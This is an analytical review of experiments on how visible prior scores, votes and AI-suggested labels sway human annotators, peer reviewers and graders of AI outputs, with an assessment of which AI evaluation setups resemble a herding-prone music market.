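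These workers earned three cents a label, so they had a strong reason to answer as quickly as possible. They also made yes-or-no judgements about search results, which is simpler than scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 5. The study shows that visible votes from peers can damage paid labelling and anything built on it, but it is weak evidence of how much such votes would affect professional graders of AI outputs.

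### A model's label on a subjective task

More recent experiments have mostly shown annotators a model's label instead of other people's. Schroeder and colleagues asked online workers to assign themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

Without suggestions, the workers chose only 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw its suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the page displayed the tags. Two versions of the page differed only in whether the heading was "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", and uptake was high in both. So the workers do not seem to have followed the tags because they especially trusted AI, or to have discounted them when they learned the source. Workers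 took longer with the suggestions, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The influence was large enough to change a researcher's conclusions. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4's measured performance on the task rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its answers had not changed.

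Taking the majority vote of five workers did little to counter the influence of the suggestions, because all five had seen the same ones. The suggestions also made the labels look more reliable. All five workers agreed on 8% of the suggested tags when working unaided, and on 38% when the page had already highlighted the tags.

Experts can also follow labels they are shown. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts, and their average agreement with a model rose from 44% to 72% when they saw its suggestions.

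### A model's verdict on AI answers

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to ordinary AI grading. Human judges read sentences from AI-written answers and the source each one cited, then decided whether the source gave full, partial or no support. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time on 22 topics where they worked unaided, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw GPT-4o's label first.

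These numbers allow a rough estimate of the label's influence. If judges copy the visible label some of the time and otherwise judge as they would have alone, they would have to copy it about 36% of the time to raise the match from 56% to 72%. The same calculation gives about 49% for the experts in *The LLM Effect*. Both estimates are in the middle of the range that seemed worth considering in the model of assigned graders. But the estimate from Thakur and colleagues assumes that the two sets of topics were equally difficult, which they may not have been.

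Judges who saw GPT-4o's labels matched the model much more often than unaided judges did, but their average score was only slightly closer to the model's. Thakur and colleagues count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. On this scale, their totals imply that GPT-4o's average score was 0.11 higher than that of unaided judges and 0.09 higher than that of judges who saw its labels.

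In a related experiment, seeing a tool's grades influenced assessors on individual topics but had no noticeable effect on the final ranking of search systems. For *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues had NIST assessors grade passages retrieved by search systems. In two versions of the task, the assessors saw only passages that a GPT-4o-based tool considered at least somewhat related to the topic, and in one of these they also saw its grades. Within a single topic, the correlation between the system rankings produced by the assessors' grades and by the tool's grades was 0.72 when the assessors saw the tool's grades and 0.62 when they didn't. Over all topics together, it was 0.87 when they saw the grades and 0.89 when they didn't, though a correlation this high left little room for an increase.

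### Did following the model make the grades worse?

More agreement with a model is harmful only if the model is wrong more often than the annotator. After their experiment, Thakur and colleagues had another person carefully reassess 537 sentence-source pairs to study the disagreements. This independent judge agreed more with GPT-4o (0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07). Both figures are low, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement, but the difference suggests that judges who moved towards the model's label often moved towards a better answer.

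*Human-AI Complementarity* tested this on questions with checkable answers. Google DeepMind had online raters judge whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. Across all 1,918 sentences, a fact-checking model was right 88% of the time and a single unaided rater 75% of the time. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The model was right on only about 60% of these, and a majority of unaided raters did better.

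Raters who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning correctly judged 86% of the sentences that the model had got right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. Their accuracy fell by about as much on the sentences that the model had got wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly change. Raters who saw only the model's search results and selected quotations did better overall, with 73% correct instead of 69%. They improved on the sentences that the model had got right, without getting worse on the others.

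The version most like a visible score showed only the model's verdict. It did not significantly reduce accuracy on the sentences the model had got wrong, whereas a verdict with a confidence level did. A bare verdict may be less persuasive than one with an argument. But each version had only about 72 raters, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Practice changed the results. In a later round, after raters had become more accurate as a group, the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters on the difficult sentences. A programme that tests a display only on new graders could therefore be wrong about how it affects experienced ones.

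### Which errors do people catch?

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the conditions under which 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

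They randomly varied three things:

- whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one;
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would get a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Having to enter a correction made participants reject fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher as a result, at 68% instead of 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The first three suggestions and the bonus had no meaningful effect. Surprisingly, three errors in a row did not make people more suspicious, though three tables may be too few to change an opinion about AI.

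Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts may explain the result.

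The type of error made the biggest difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising an error required understanding the rules for which figures count, they caught only 31%. This is discouraging for AI grading, where people are most useful for judgements that a simple check can't settle.

But people who missed an error weren't necessarily following the suggestion. In one difficult table the suggested figure was right, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The rest seem to have misunderstood the table, and many of those who missed the rule-based errors may have done the same. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working without suggestions, so the experiment shows how the checking varied with the conditions, but not how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

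### When one model scores everything first

When every grader sees the same AI judge's scores before grading, the judge's consistent preferences don't average out. If each grader moves a third of the way towards the judge's score, the average moves by a third of the judge's error, however many graders there are.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had 21 professional translators grade translations from English into German. A tool based on GPT-4 first marked possible errors, and the translators could remove, change or add to these marks before scoring each translation from 0 to 100. The tool never suggested a score, but the average was 76.7, compared with 81.8 from translators who started with unmarked text. The marks probably lowered scores by drawing attention to faults.

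The translators did not simply accept the marks. Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations in ways the tool did not mark, and the assisted translators marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for unassisted ones. Right after such an error, the assisted translators also became less willing to accept the tool's other marks. But they scored the damaged version lower than the original less often (76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted translators).

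Assisted translators' scores also agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.38 without assistance. Some of that increase must come from seeing the same marks. But part of it is real, because the assisted scores also matched a separate set of expert evaluations better than the unassisted scores did.

A drop that is smaller for some translation systems than for others could distort a comparison between them. Both the tool and the translators who used it ranked GPT-4's translations first, and Zouhar and colleagues took this as a sign that the method favours systems built on the same model. GPT-4's translations may have been the best, but a developer could not tell from the assisted grades alone.

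Another AI judge might not be an independent check. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges also change their scores when they can see information from an earlier evaluation. Neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case where the researchers tried them.

### Marks from other people

No experiment seems to have shown graders of a chatbot's answers the scores that other people gave those answers. The closest is *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), which used translations from the same 2023 competition as Zouhar and colleagues. Google asked professional translators to review error marks made by themselves, another translator or an AI tool. The translators did not know which of these sources the marks came from. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones, and the final marks determined the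 score.

The translators kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, 62% to 67% of another translator's, and about 48% of the AI tools'. They did not know whose marks they were seeing, so the difference reflects how much they agreed with the marks rather than whom they trusted.

To measure undue influence, Riley and colleagues added false marks at random places where none of three earlier translators had seen a problem. Someone working alone would almost never mark these as major errors. The reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in translations from Chinese into English and 25% in translations from English into German. A few reviewers were responsible for much of this. One kept 79% of the false marks, while the median reviewer kept 9% in Chinese-to-English translations and 14% in English-to-German ones. Because graders can differ this much, a panel of three that happens to include such a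 reviewer would be influenced much more than the average suggests.

Reviewing still improved the evaluations. Riley and colleagues tested this by comparing evaluations that had no person in common, because reviewers could agree with the marks they had seen simply by copying them. For example, one translator reviewed their own marks, a second reviewed a third's, and the researchers checked whether the two final versions ranked the translations alike. Agreement rose in both language pairs, mostly because reviewers found errors that the first person had missed.

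Some of that improvement came from the extra time spent on each translation. When translators reviewed their own marks, agreement with other people's unreviewed evaluations rose more than half as much as when they reviewed someone else's. The experiment also did not compare reviewing with having two people mark the errors separately and then combining the results.

Visible scores may not be as harmless as these marks. A mark points to particular words, so a translator can check whether they contain an error. A grader who sees a colleague's 2 out of 5 can't tell from it what was wrong with the answer, and so can only trust the score or ignore it. The translators also didn't know whose marks they were reviewing, and none of these experiments measured the pressure to agree with named colleagues on a standing panel.

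## Do experts follow the scores of other experts?

Researchers made up scores and showed them to medical faculty as if they came from other reviewers. The faculty changed their own scores nearly half the time, even though experts have more reason than website voters or crowd workers to trust their own judgement.

### Scores from reviewers who didn't exist

*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, reports a test run in 2017 during a small competition for short proposals about health problems that computation might help solve. In the test, 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools reviewed the 47 proposals. Reviewers first gave a proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best) without seeing anyone else's. Most of them then saw their own score next to a range, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The range always lay entirely above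 or below the reviewer's score, so the other reviewers all seemed to disagree with it. Reviewers could then change their score. The organisers used only the first scores to award the prizes.

Reviewers who saw a range changed their score in 47% of reviews. They usually moved by one point, and in all but one case towards the range. A control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed a score. That group produced only 30 reviews, so its true rate of change could have been as high as 10%, still far below 47%.

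The reviewers were anonymous to each other, so social pressure probably played little part. But they don't seem to have weighed the scores very carefully as evidence. The researchers randomly described the other reviewers as data scientists or as life scientists in a similar field, and reviewers followed both about equally often. The scores may have acted as anchors whatever their source, or reviewers may have thought both kinds of expertise were relevant to a proposal about computation and health.

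Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that only two of six winning proposals would still have won on the revised scores. This result is a poor guide to what would happen if reviewers saw real scores. For most reviewers, the invented scores were set at random above or below their own, so following them added noise to the results. Real scores come from people who have read the proposal. A reviewer who moves towards them will often move towards the panel's average, which needn't change the ranking.

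The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 25 percentage points less often than less cited reviewers, and men changed theirs about 13 points less often than women. Neither group had an obvious reason to be more confident. Men's first scores were no closer than women's to the average of the other reviewers, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer than anyone else's. Teplitskiy and colleagues could not assign citation counts or gender at random, so something else may explain the differences. When most of a panel moves towards the middle and one person doesn't, the average shifts towards that person.

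### Do low scores pull harder than high ones?

Reviewers who had given one of the highest scores lowered it 64% of the time, but those who had given one of the lowest raised it only 24% of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that this favours cautious proposals, because risky ones tend to get both very high and very low scores, and reviewers are more likely to revise the high ones.

However, this comparison was not random, because reviewers at the ends of the scale could see only scores above their own or only scores below. Someone who gives a 1 may have found a fatal flaw, and learning that other people liked the proposal doesn't remove it. Reviewers who gave scores from 3 to 6 saw a higher or lower range at random, and they changed their scores about half the time either way.

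*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined this experiment with a second one, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals for microbiome research, with awards of up to $50,000 for five winners. Together, the experiments had 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers in the second experiment saw a range of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 on a nine-point scale, regardless of their own score, so some saw a range that included it. Compared with that group, reviewers who saw lower scores reduced their own by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

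Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias. The economist Kevin Boudreau disputes it in a review of 52 experiments on peer review. As Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out, the difference nearly disappears among reviewers with middling scores, who had room to move either way. But Lane and colleagues analysed those reviewers in several ways, and the size of the difference depends on the method:

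| Reviews | Change after lower scores | Change after higher scores | Difference in size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.76 | +0.45 | 0.31 |
| Middling scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 | 0.06 |
| Middling scores, adjusted for the exact first score and the reviewer's characteristics | −0.66 | +0.50 | 0.16 |
| Middling scores, comparing each reviewer's own reviews | −0.91 | +0.51 | 0.40 |

All three differences for middling scores could be due to chance. Boudreau estimates a standard error of about 0.10 for the first, and the same method gives 0.11 and 0.22 for the other two. So low scores may influence experts somewhat more than high ones, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that experts follow scores in both directions. Other settings don't show a consistent pattern. On the news site where researchers cast false votes, only the up votes changed the final ratings.

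These results also suggest a pull (w) of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, because reviewers with middling scores moved about 0.6 points towards ranges whose midpoints were typically two or three points away. In the model of assigned graders, a pull of 0.3 gives the first of three scores half the total weight instead of a third.

Visible scores could influence graders more or less than they influenced these reviewers. The reviewers had already committed to a score, and a grader who sees a colleague's score before forming an opinion may follow it more. But several reviewers who all agree are probably more persuasive than one colleague. Almost nobody moved away from the invented scores, but in the first experiment reviewers left more than half of their own scores unchanged, so Boudreau goes too far in describing the convergence as nearly universal.

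### Reasons found afterwards

In the second experiment, reviewers also had to explain their decisions. One had given a proposal a 5, saw a range of 1–3 and changed the score to 3. The reviewer explained that the applicants had not said how they would deal with another factor that affects gut bacteria, so nobody could tell what had caused the results. Another reviewer, who had given a 2 and saw a range of 4–6, kept the score and wrote, "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

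Reviewers who saw lower scores discussed the merits of the proposal in 85% of their comments, compared with 74% for those who saw higher scores and 62% for those who saw a range that included their own score. Most of the other comments expressed confidence in the first score or noted that others agreed with it.

Lane and colleagues conclude that low scores made reviewers search harder for weaknesses. Boudreau thinks the reviewers may have been justifying a move towards the number they had seen. We can't tell from the comments which is right. The objection about gut bacteria may be sound, in which case the low range helped the reviewer notice a real problem. But the researchers chose that range at random, and the reviewer might well have kept the 5 after seeing a range of 4–6.

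Many grading programmes ask graders to justify their scores in writing. This may make graders more careful, but a detailed and accurate justification isn't evidence that the grader reached the score independently.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

Reviewers for computer science conferences usually score papers separately, then read each other's reviews and discuss them. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the person who opens the discussion influences the result. They ran the experiment at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, without telling the reviewers.

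The researchers selected 1,544 papers that seemed likely to be borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. For 755 of these, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and later asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. This was meant to vary the order of speakers between the two groups of papers while keeping the mix of people taking part the same.

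Reviewers were free to ignore the requests, but many complied. The most positive reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of the papers in the first group and 9% in the second. On a scale from 1 to 6, the initial scores of the reviewers who opened discussions averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% of those in the second, whereas herding would have given the first group the higher rate. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .122). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher for the first group, so asking the most positive reviewer to start is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by more than about a point. The requests changed the opener for fewer than half of the papers, so actually having that reviewer speak first could have had about twice the effect,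 but still a small one.

The reviewers seem to have influenced each other, since their scores moved closer together. In both groups, the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth. Positive openers lowered their own scores by an average of 0.10 and negative openers raised theirs by 0.20, but the other reviewers' changes offset this, so the average of all reviewers' scores rose by only 0.01 in each group. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that reviewers tended to converge on the mean of their first scores, regardless of who opened the discussion.

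For example, suppose the same three graders, whose blind scores are 2, 4 and 4, then see all three scores and each move halfway towards the average. Their scores become 2.7, 3.7 and 3.7, and the average is still 3.3, no matter who speaks first. When they scored one after another, the order mattered because the first grader influenced the others without being influenced by them. When everyone already has a blind score, the graders all influence each other, and the effects on the average cancel out.

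The changes cancel out only if everyone moves by about the same proportion. If the grader who gave the 2 keeps that score, the average falls to 3.1. Among the medical faculty, highly cited reviewers and those who gave very low scores were the least likely to change their scores, so a discussion can favour one person's opinion even when the order of speakers makes no difference.

Blind scores may also help in other ways. By the time the discussion opened, the ICML reviewers could read each other's reviews, so the opener's opinion wasn't new to them. They had also written their own reviews, which gave them reasons to weigh against the opener's. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been too attached to their existing opinions to follow the opener.

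Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a group discussion predicted the group's decision well. In two of those studies, the people who spoke first had volunteered to do so, so they may have been more assertive than the rest. The absence of herding at ICML could therefore be due to the random choice of who spoke first as much as to the blind scores. To separate the two, researchers would need some papers whose reviewers started the discussion without having scored them, and ICML had none.

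The result also calls for caution because the senior conference members who decided which papers to accept could read the reviews and might have corrected for a lopsided discussion. However, the reviewers' own scores show no sign of such a discussion either. Some openers may also have moved the others in the opposite direction to their own first scores. A critic who opens by conceding a few points might make the others more favourable, which would fit the higher acceptance rate in the second group.

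The ICML procedure resembles adjudication between graders who have already scored an answer, and its result is reassuring about programmes that work that way. The result provides little evidence about programmes in which graders see a colleague's score before giving their own, because the procedure is much less like those.

### Can experts let go of their own first score?

Scoring blind first could have a drawback if people stick to a wrong first score. Conference reviewers often seem reluctant to change their minds. At one conference in 2018, they changed only 13% of their scores after reading the authors' responses. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, asked whether reviewers are reluctant because they anchor on their own first scores.

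The experimenters wrote a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products online, and asked 108 computer science researchers, nearly all PhD students, to review it. Half of the participants saw an animated graph in which the tool improved the main result from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this second group had scored the paper, an experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. The paper's authors were clearly not to blame for the fault, so reviewers had no reason to keep penalising the paper for it.

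| Average score | Frozen graph | Same reviewers after the correction | Working graph from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

After seeing the working graph, reviewers who had first seen the frozen one scored the evidence about the same as people who had seen the working graph from the start. The overall scores are less informative because the frozen graph had initially lowered them by only half a point, and the correction closed about three-quarters of that gap. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring in either score, but with 54 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect. The 13 least confident reviewers in the frozen-graph group ended about half a point below their counterparts in the other group, which might be due to anchoring or chance.

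The experiment is about a reviewer's own earlier score, so it doesn't show whether experts anchor on other people's scores. It does weaken one objection to blind scoring, because these reviewers were willing to revise a considered judgement when they saw that it rested on a mistake. Eickhoff's crowd workers became less accurate after committing to a first answer, but they had given that answer before reading the document.

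Graders who disagree about a chatbot's answer rarely have evidence as clear as a repaired graph. If one grader shows another that a drug dose in the answer is wrong, the second is in roughly the same position as Liu's reviewers. But no comparable evidence can settle a disagreement about whether the tone is too cold, and the experiment doesn't show how much either grader would or should change their score in that case.

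### Separate panels judging the same work

The members of a panel may agree only because they have copied each other, so a better test is to give the same work to several panels that have no contact, much as the music experiment did with songs. If discussion helps people recognise quality, different panels should agree with each other more after discussion than before.

Stelmakh and colleagues cite a test of this kind by Hofer and colleagues (2000). Thirteen physicians read the hospital records of 95 patients who had suffered serious complications, such as kidney failure. They rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and rated the records again. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

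| | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether care caused the problem, within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Quality of care, within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Physicians agreed much more with their partners after the discussion, but hardly any more with members of other pairs. Even that small improvement between pairs overstates the benefit of discussion, because a hospital that wanted the best estimate would average each pair's two ratings, which removes some individual error without any discussion. Dividing the agreement between pairs by (1 + agreement within pairs)/2 estimates how well the averages of two different pairs would match. By this measure, the discussions made almost no difference: the estimate went from 0.49 to 0.47 for the cause of the problem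 and from 0.21 to 0.22 for the quality of care.

Partners also agreed more with each other than with other physicians before they had discussed a record, apparently because they had learned each other's standards from earlier cases. Graders on a standing panel could become more alike in the same way, even if they never saw each other's scores for the answer they were grading.

Boudreau describes a similar result from a grant-reviewing experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) at the Academy of Finland, which funds research. Fogelholm's team matched 30 reviewers by expertise and divided them at random between two panels, which assessed the same 65 proposals. In each panel, two members scored each proposal from 1 to 6, then the panel discussed it and agreed on a final score.

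Discussion did not make a proposal's outcome depend less on which panel reviewed it. The two panels' final scores had an agreement of 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and averaging the two first scores in each panel gave the same figure. The final scores differed by two points or more for 26% of the proposals, compared with 14% for the averages. Part of that gap is automatic, because averages are less often extreme. But the panels also agreed slightly less often about which proposals deserved funding when they used their final scores (65%) than when they used the averages (69%).

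### What panels agree on when they agree

A third experiment, with four panels, suggests one reason why discussion brings scores closer together within a panel but not between panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. The panels followed NIH procedure and drew on the same set of 25 real cancer research applications. Three members of a panel read each application and scored it from 1 to 9 before the meeting. At the meeting, they announced their scores, discussed the application and gave final scores.

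*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement among grant reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

Carnes and Pier conclude that discussion made the panels agree less with each other. The evidence for a decline is weak, because both figures are close to zero and no panel discussed all 25 applications. But panels should have agreed more than individuals even without discussion, since averaging several scores removes some individual differences. If single reviewers agree at 0.08, the standard formula predicts about 0.2 for averages of three blind scores, and the panels' agreement was lower than that.

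Video recordings of the meetings suggest a possible cause. NIH attaches an adjective to each score but leaves reviewers to decide how an "exceptional" application differs from an "outstanding" one. Reviewers therefore spent some time discussing what the scores meant, or telling a colleague that a score didn't fit the comments. The 2017 article takes its title from one such remark. The more time a panel spent on this, the more its members' scores converged (the correlation was 0.94), but with only four panels, this is weak evidence. The explanation is still plausible, because each panel can settle on its own meaning for a 3 without knowing what the others have decided.

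This could easily happen in AI grading. A rubric with the ratings "helpful" and "very helpful" leaves a similar gap, and graders who discuss their scores will tend to fill it in their own way. Each team may then develop its own consistent standard, which is useful when one team grades both of the models being compared but a problem when different teams grade them.

NIH procedure also makes some scores visible. Panel members who were not among an application's three assigned readers score it last. Under the rules, they should either stay within the range those three announced or tell the panel that they are going outside it. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019), in *Laughter and the Chair*, describe these members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. An average of twelve scores from such a panel may therefore contain little more independent judgement than the three readers' scores alone.

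### How far the comparison with parallel worlds goes

In the music market, visible download counts made the worlds differ from each other more than groups that chose independently did. None of the panel experiments clearly shows a similar effect. The panels already differed because they had different members, and discussion did not change those differences much. Boudreau concludes from the wider literature that a reviewer's identity and expertise are the main influences on an evaluation. Discussion mostly reduced the disagreement inside each panel, which might have warned people using the scores that another panel could reach a different verdict.

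An early lead also has no obvious way to grow in these panels. A high download count brought a song more listeners in the music market, but a high score doesn't bring more reviewers to an application that an NIH panel is discussing. A poor early score can still end an application's chances, because the panels discuss only the applications with the best first scores.

A panel's agreement can be more misleading when its members would have agreed less on their own. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several studies in which agreement between individual reviewers was only about 0.2, although two others found much more. In one of those two, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, reviewers for a European research programme already agreed closely before their consensus meetings, so the meetings had little disagreement to remove. *Grant reviewer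 perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that panel discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

Experts who judge AI outputs can disagree as much as grant reviewers do. In *The Alien Space of Science*, experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, which is only about 0.16 on a scale where chance is 0. The comparison was small, and agreement is probably higher on easier material. But if three such experts discussed the reports and then announced a unanimous choice, that would be poor evidence that three other experts would choose the same one.

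## Which ways of grading AI outputs resemble the music market?

In the music market, songs that got ahead by chance attracted more listeners. Four features of the market helped such leads to grow:

- People chose which songs to play.
- They could see a running tally of earlier downloads.
- In experiment 2, the tally also decided which songs came first on the page.
- Success was a count of downloads, not an average score.

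Extra attention can raise an item's count without changing its average. If 30% of listeners download a song, 100 plays produce 30 downloads and 200 plays produce 60, although people like the song equally well in both cases. Extra attention even tends to correct an average that began with a lucky high score. An unlucky low score is harder to correct, because people who choose what to judge may avoid the item, leaving it without the judgements that would raise its average.

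A lead can grow even if not all four conditions hold. The songs in experiment 1 appeared in random order, and early leads still made a difference. A website that sorts items by votes can also favour the leader without showing any numbers. But a lead can't attract more judgements if every item gets a fixed number of assigned graders.

This table compares the music market with five ways of judging AI models or collecting preferences to train them:

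| | People choose what to judge | Earlier verdicts visible | Earlier verdicts affect what people see first | Success is a count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music market, experiment 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Music market, experiment 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert comparisons (GDPval) | No | Not stated | No | No, a win rate |
| Reviewing another annotator's label | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes, with disputed items first | No, one final label |
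| Arena votes | No | No | Partly, since leading models may appear more often | No, a rating based on wins and losses |
| Reddit votes used as training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likes and downloads on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Experts who compare unlabelled work

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, has little in common with the music market. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts from the relevant occupation compare unlabeled work by AI models and by people. Each model did each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The number of graders was fixed, so an early win couldn't attract more of them, and more graders wouldn't have raised the model's win rate anyway.

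It is less clear whether the graders could see each other's choices. Patwardhan and colleagues call the comparisons blind, meaning that OpenAI hid which model had produced the work, but they don't mention whether it also hid the other graders' verdicts. The published agreement between graders, 71%, can't show whether those verdicts were visible. Graders who would agree 60% of the time on their own would also reach 71% if they copied a visible choice just over a quarter of the time.

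Hiding the models' names didn't work perfectly either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have been influenced by its reputation, which comes partly from other people's earlier verdicts.

In June 2026, mathematicians graded AI-written proofs under an arrangement that allowed more contact between graders. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 referees met in person at Harvard to assess 39 solutions to ten unpublished research problems. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names and assigned two or three referees to each, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and the organisers told them to make their own judgements.

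Referees could still influence each other under that rule, since asking why a lemma holds reveals a doubt about it. With only two or three referees per solution, one referee's doubt could change the verdict. The editors then read the reports and chose a single verdict for each solution. They also published the reports, so outsiders can see where the referees disagreed.

Two experts worked more independently in *Peers4U* (2026), a study of virtual classmates for children's maths lessons. They rated 266 messages separately, then met to compare their scores and comments. The study reports that their scores differed by 0.39 points on average before that meeting, which shows how closely they agreed without seeing each other's scores. They had already compared their judgements on three practice sessions, which may have made their ratings more alike, but the figure is still much more informative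 than one from after the meeting would have been.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses an AI judge instead of experts to compare work on GDPval tasks. The judge receives the task, the scoring criteria, the source material and the two pieces of work, but no earlier verdict. An early score therefore can't spread, although any bias in the judge will affect every comparison.

### Reviewers who open someone else's label

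In commercial labelling software, one person often labels an item and a reviewer checks the label. According to HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, the reviewer opens the first person's work and can accept it, correct and accept it, or reject it. Accepting takes a single click, which is less work than correcting a label. Encord's software is similar, and its reviewers can't skip a task, so they can't choose what to judge. Snorkel AI's reviewers can see every annotator's label and name, which could add pressure to agree with particular colleagues.

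These manuals describe what the software allows, but not which settings an AI company uses. A company could buy the same software and have every grader work independently, so readers of its published results would need to know which procedure it used.

Label Studio can also use earlier labels to decide what reviewers see first. One setting starts with the items on which annotators disagreed most. This is nearly the opposite of the music market, because the extra attention goes to doubtful items instead of popular ones. It should help reviewers find mistakes, except those that every annotator made.

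In this arrangement, reviewers can also influence annotators. A project manager can set Label Studio to pause annotators whose work reviewers accept too rarely. Under some settings, a paused annotator can correct rejected labels but not start new work. This gives annotators a reason to guess what a reviewer wants, even if they never see the reviewer's opinion of an item before labelling it.

The first mark can be wrong even when a question has a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues' test of AI on physics research problems, several answers first marked wrong proved to be right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. A grading program may fail to recognise a correct answer written in a different form, or the official solution may be wrong. A reviewer who compares the answers carefully should catch the first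 kind of error. But if the official solution is wrong, it supports the mistaken mark, so the reviewer has little reason to look again.

The first label often comes from a model, and it can influence annotators just as a colleague's label can. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, reviewers see an AI judge's proposed label but have to select a label themselves. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. The change is sensible because agreeing now takes as much effort as disagreeing, but reviewers still see the proposed label. The system then uses the reviewers' labels to decide which AI judges are accurate enough to use. If reviewers followed the proposed labels, a judge that gives similar labels will seem more accurate than it is.

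Researchers sometimes try blind labelling and then abandon it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a language model's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried hiding the model's labels from the annotators, but showed them again for the rest of the study. The final labels may be good, but the annotators' agreement is weak evidence of that because both had seen the same suggestions.

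OpenAI used successive reviews to prepare the GDPval tasks, not to grade the models' work. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three reviews, and experts revised it between reviews, so later reviewers judged a version that earlier reviewers had helped shape. That is reasonable when the aim is to improve a task, but the reviews can't be counted as independent opinions of it.

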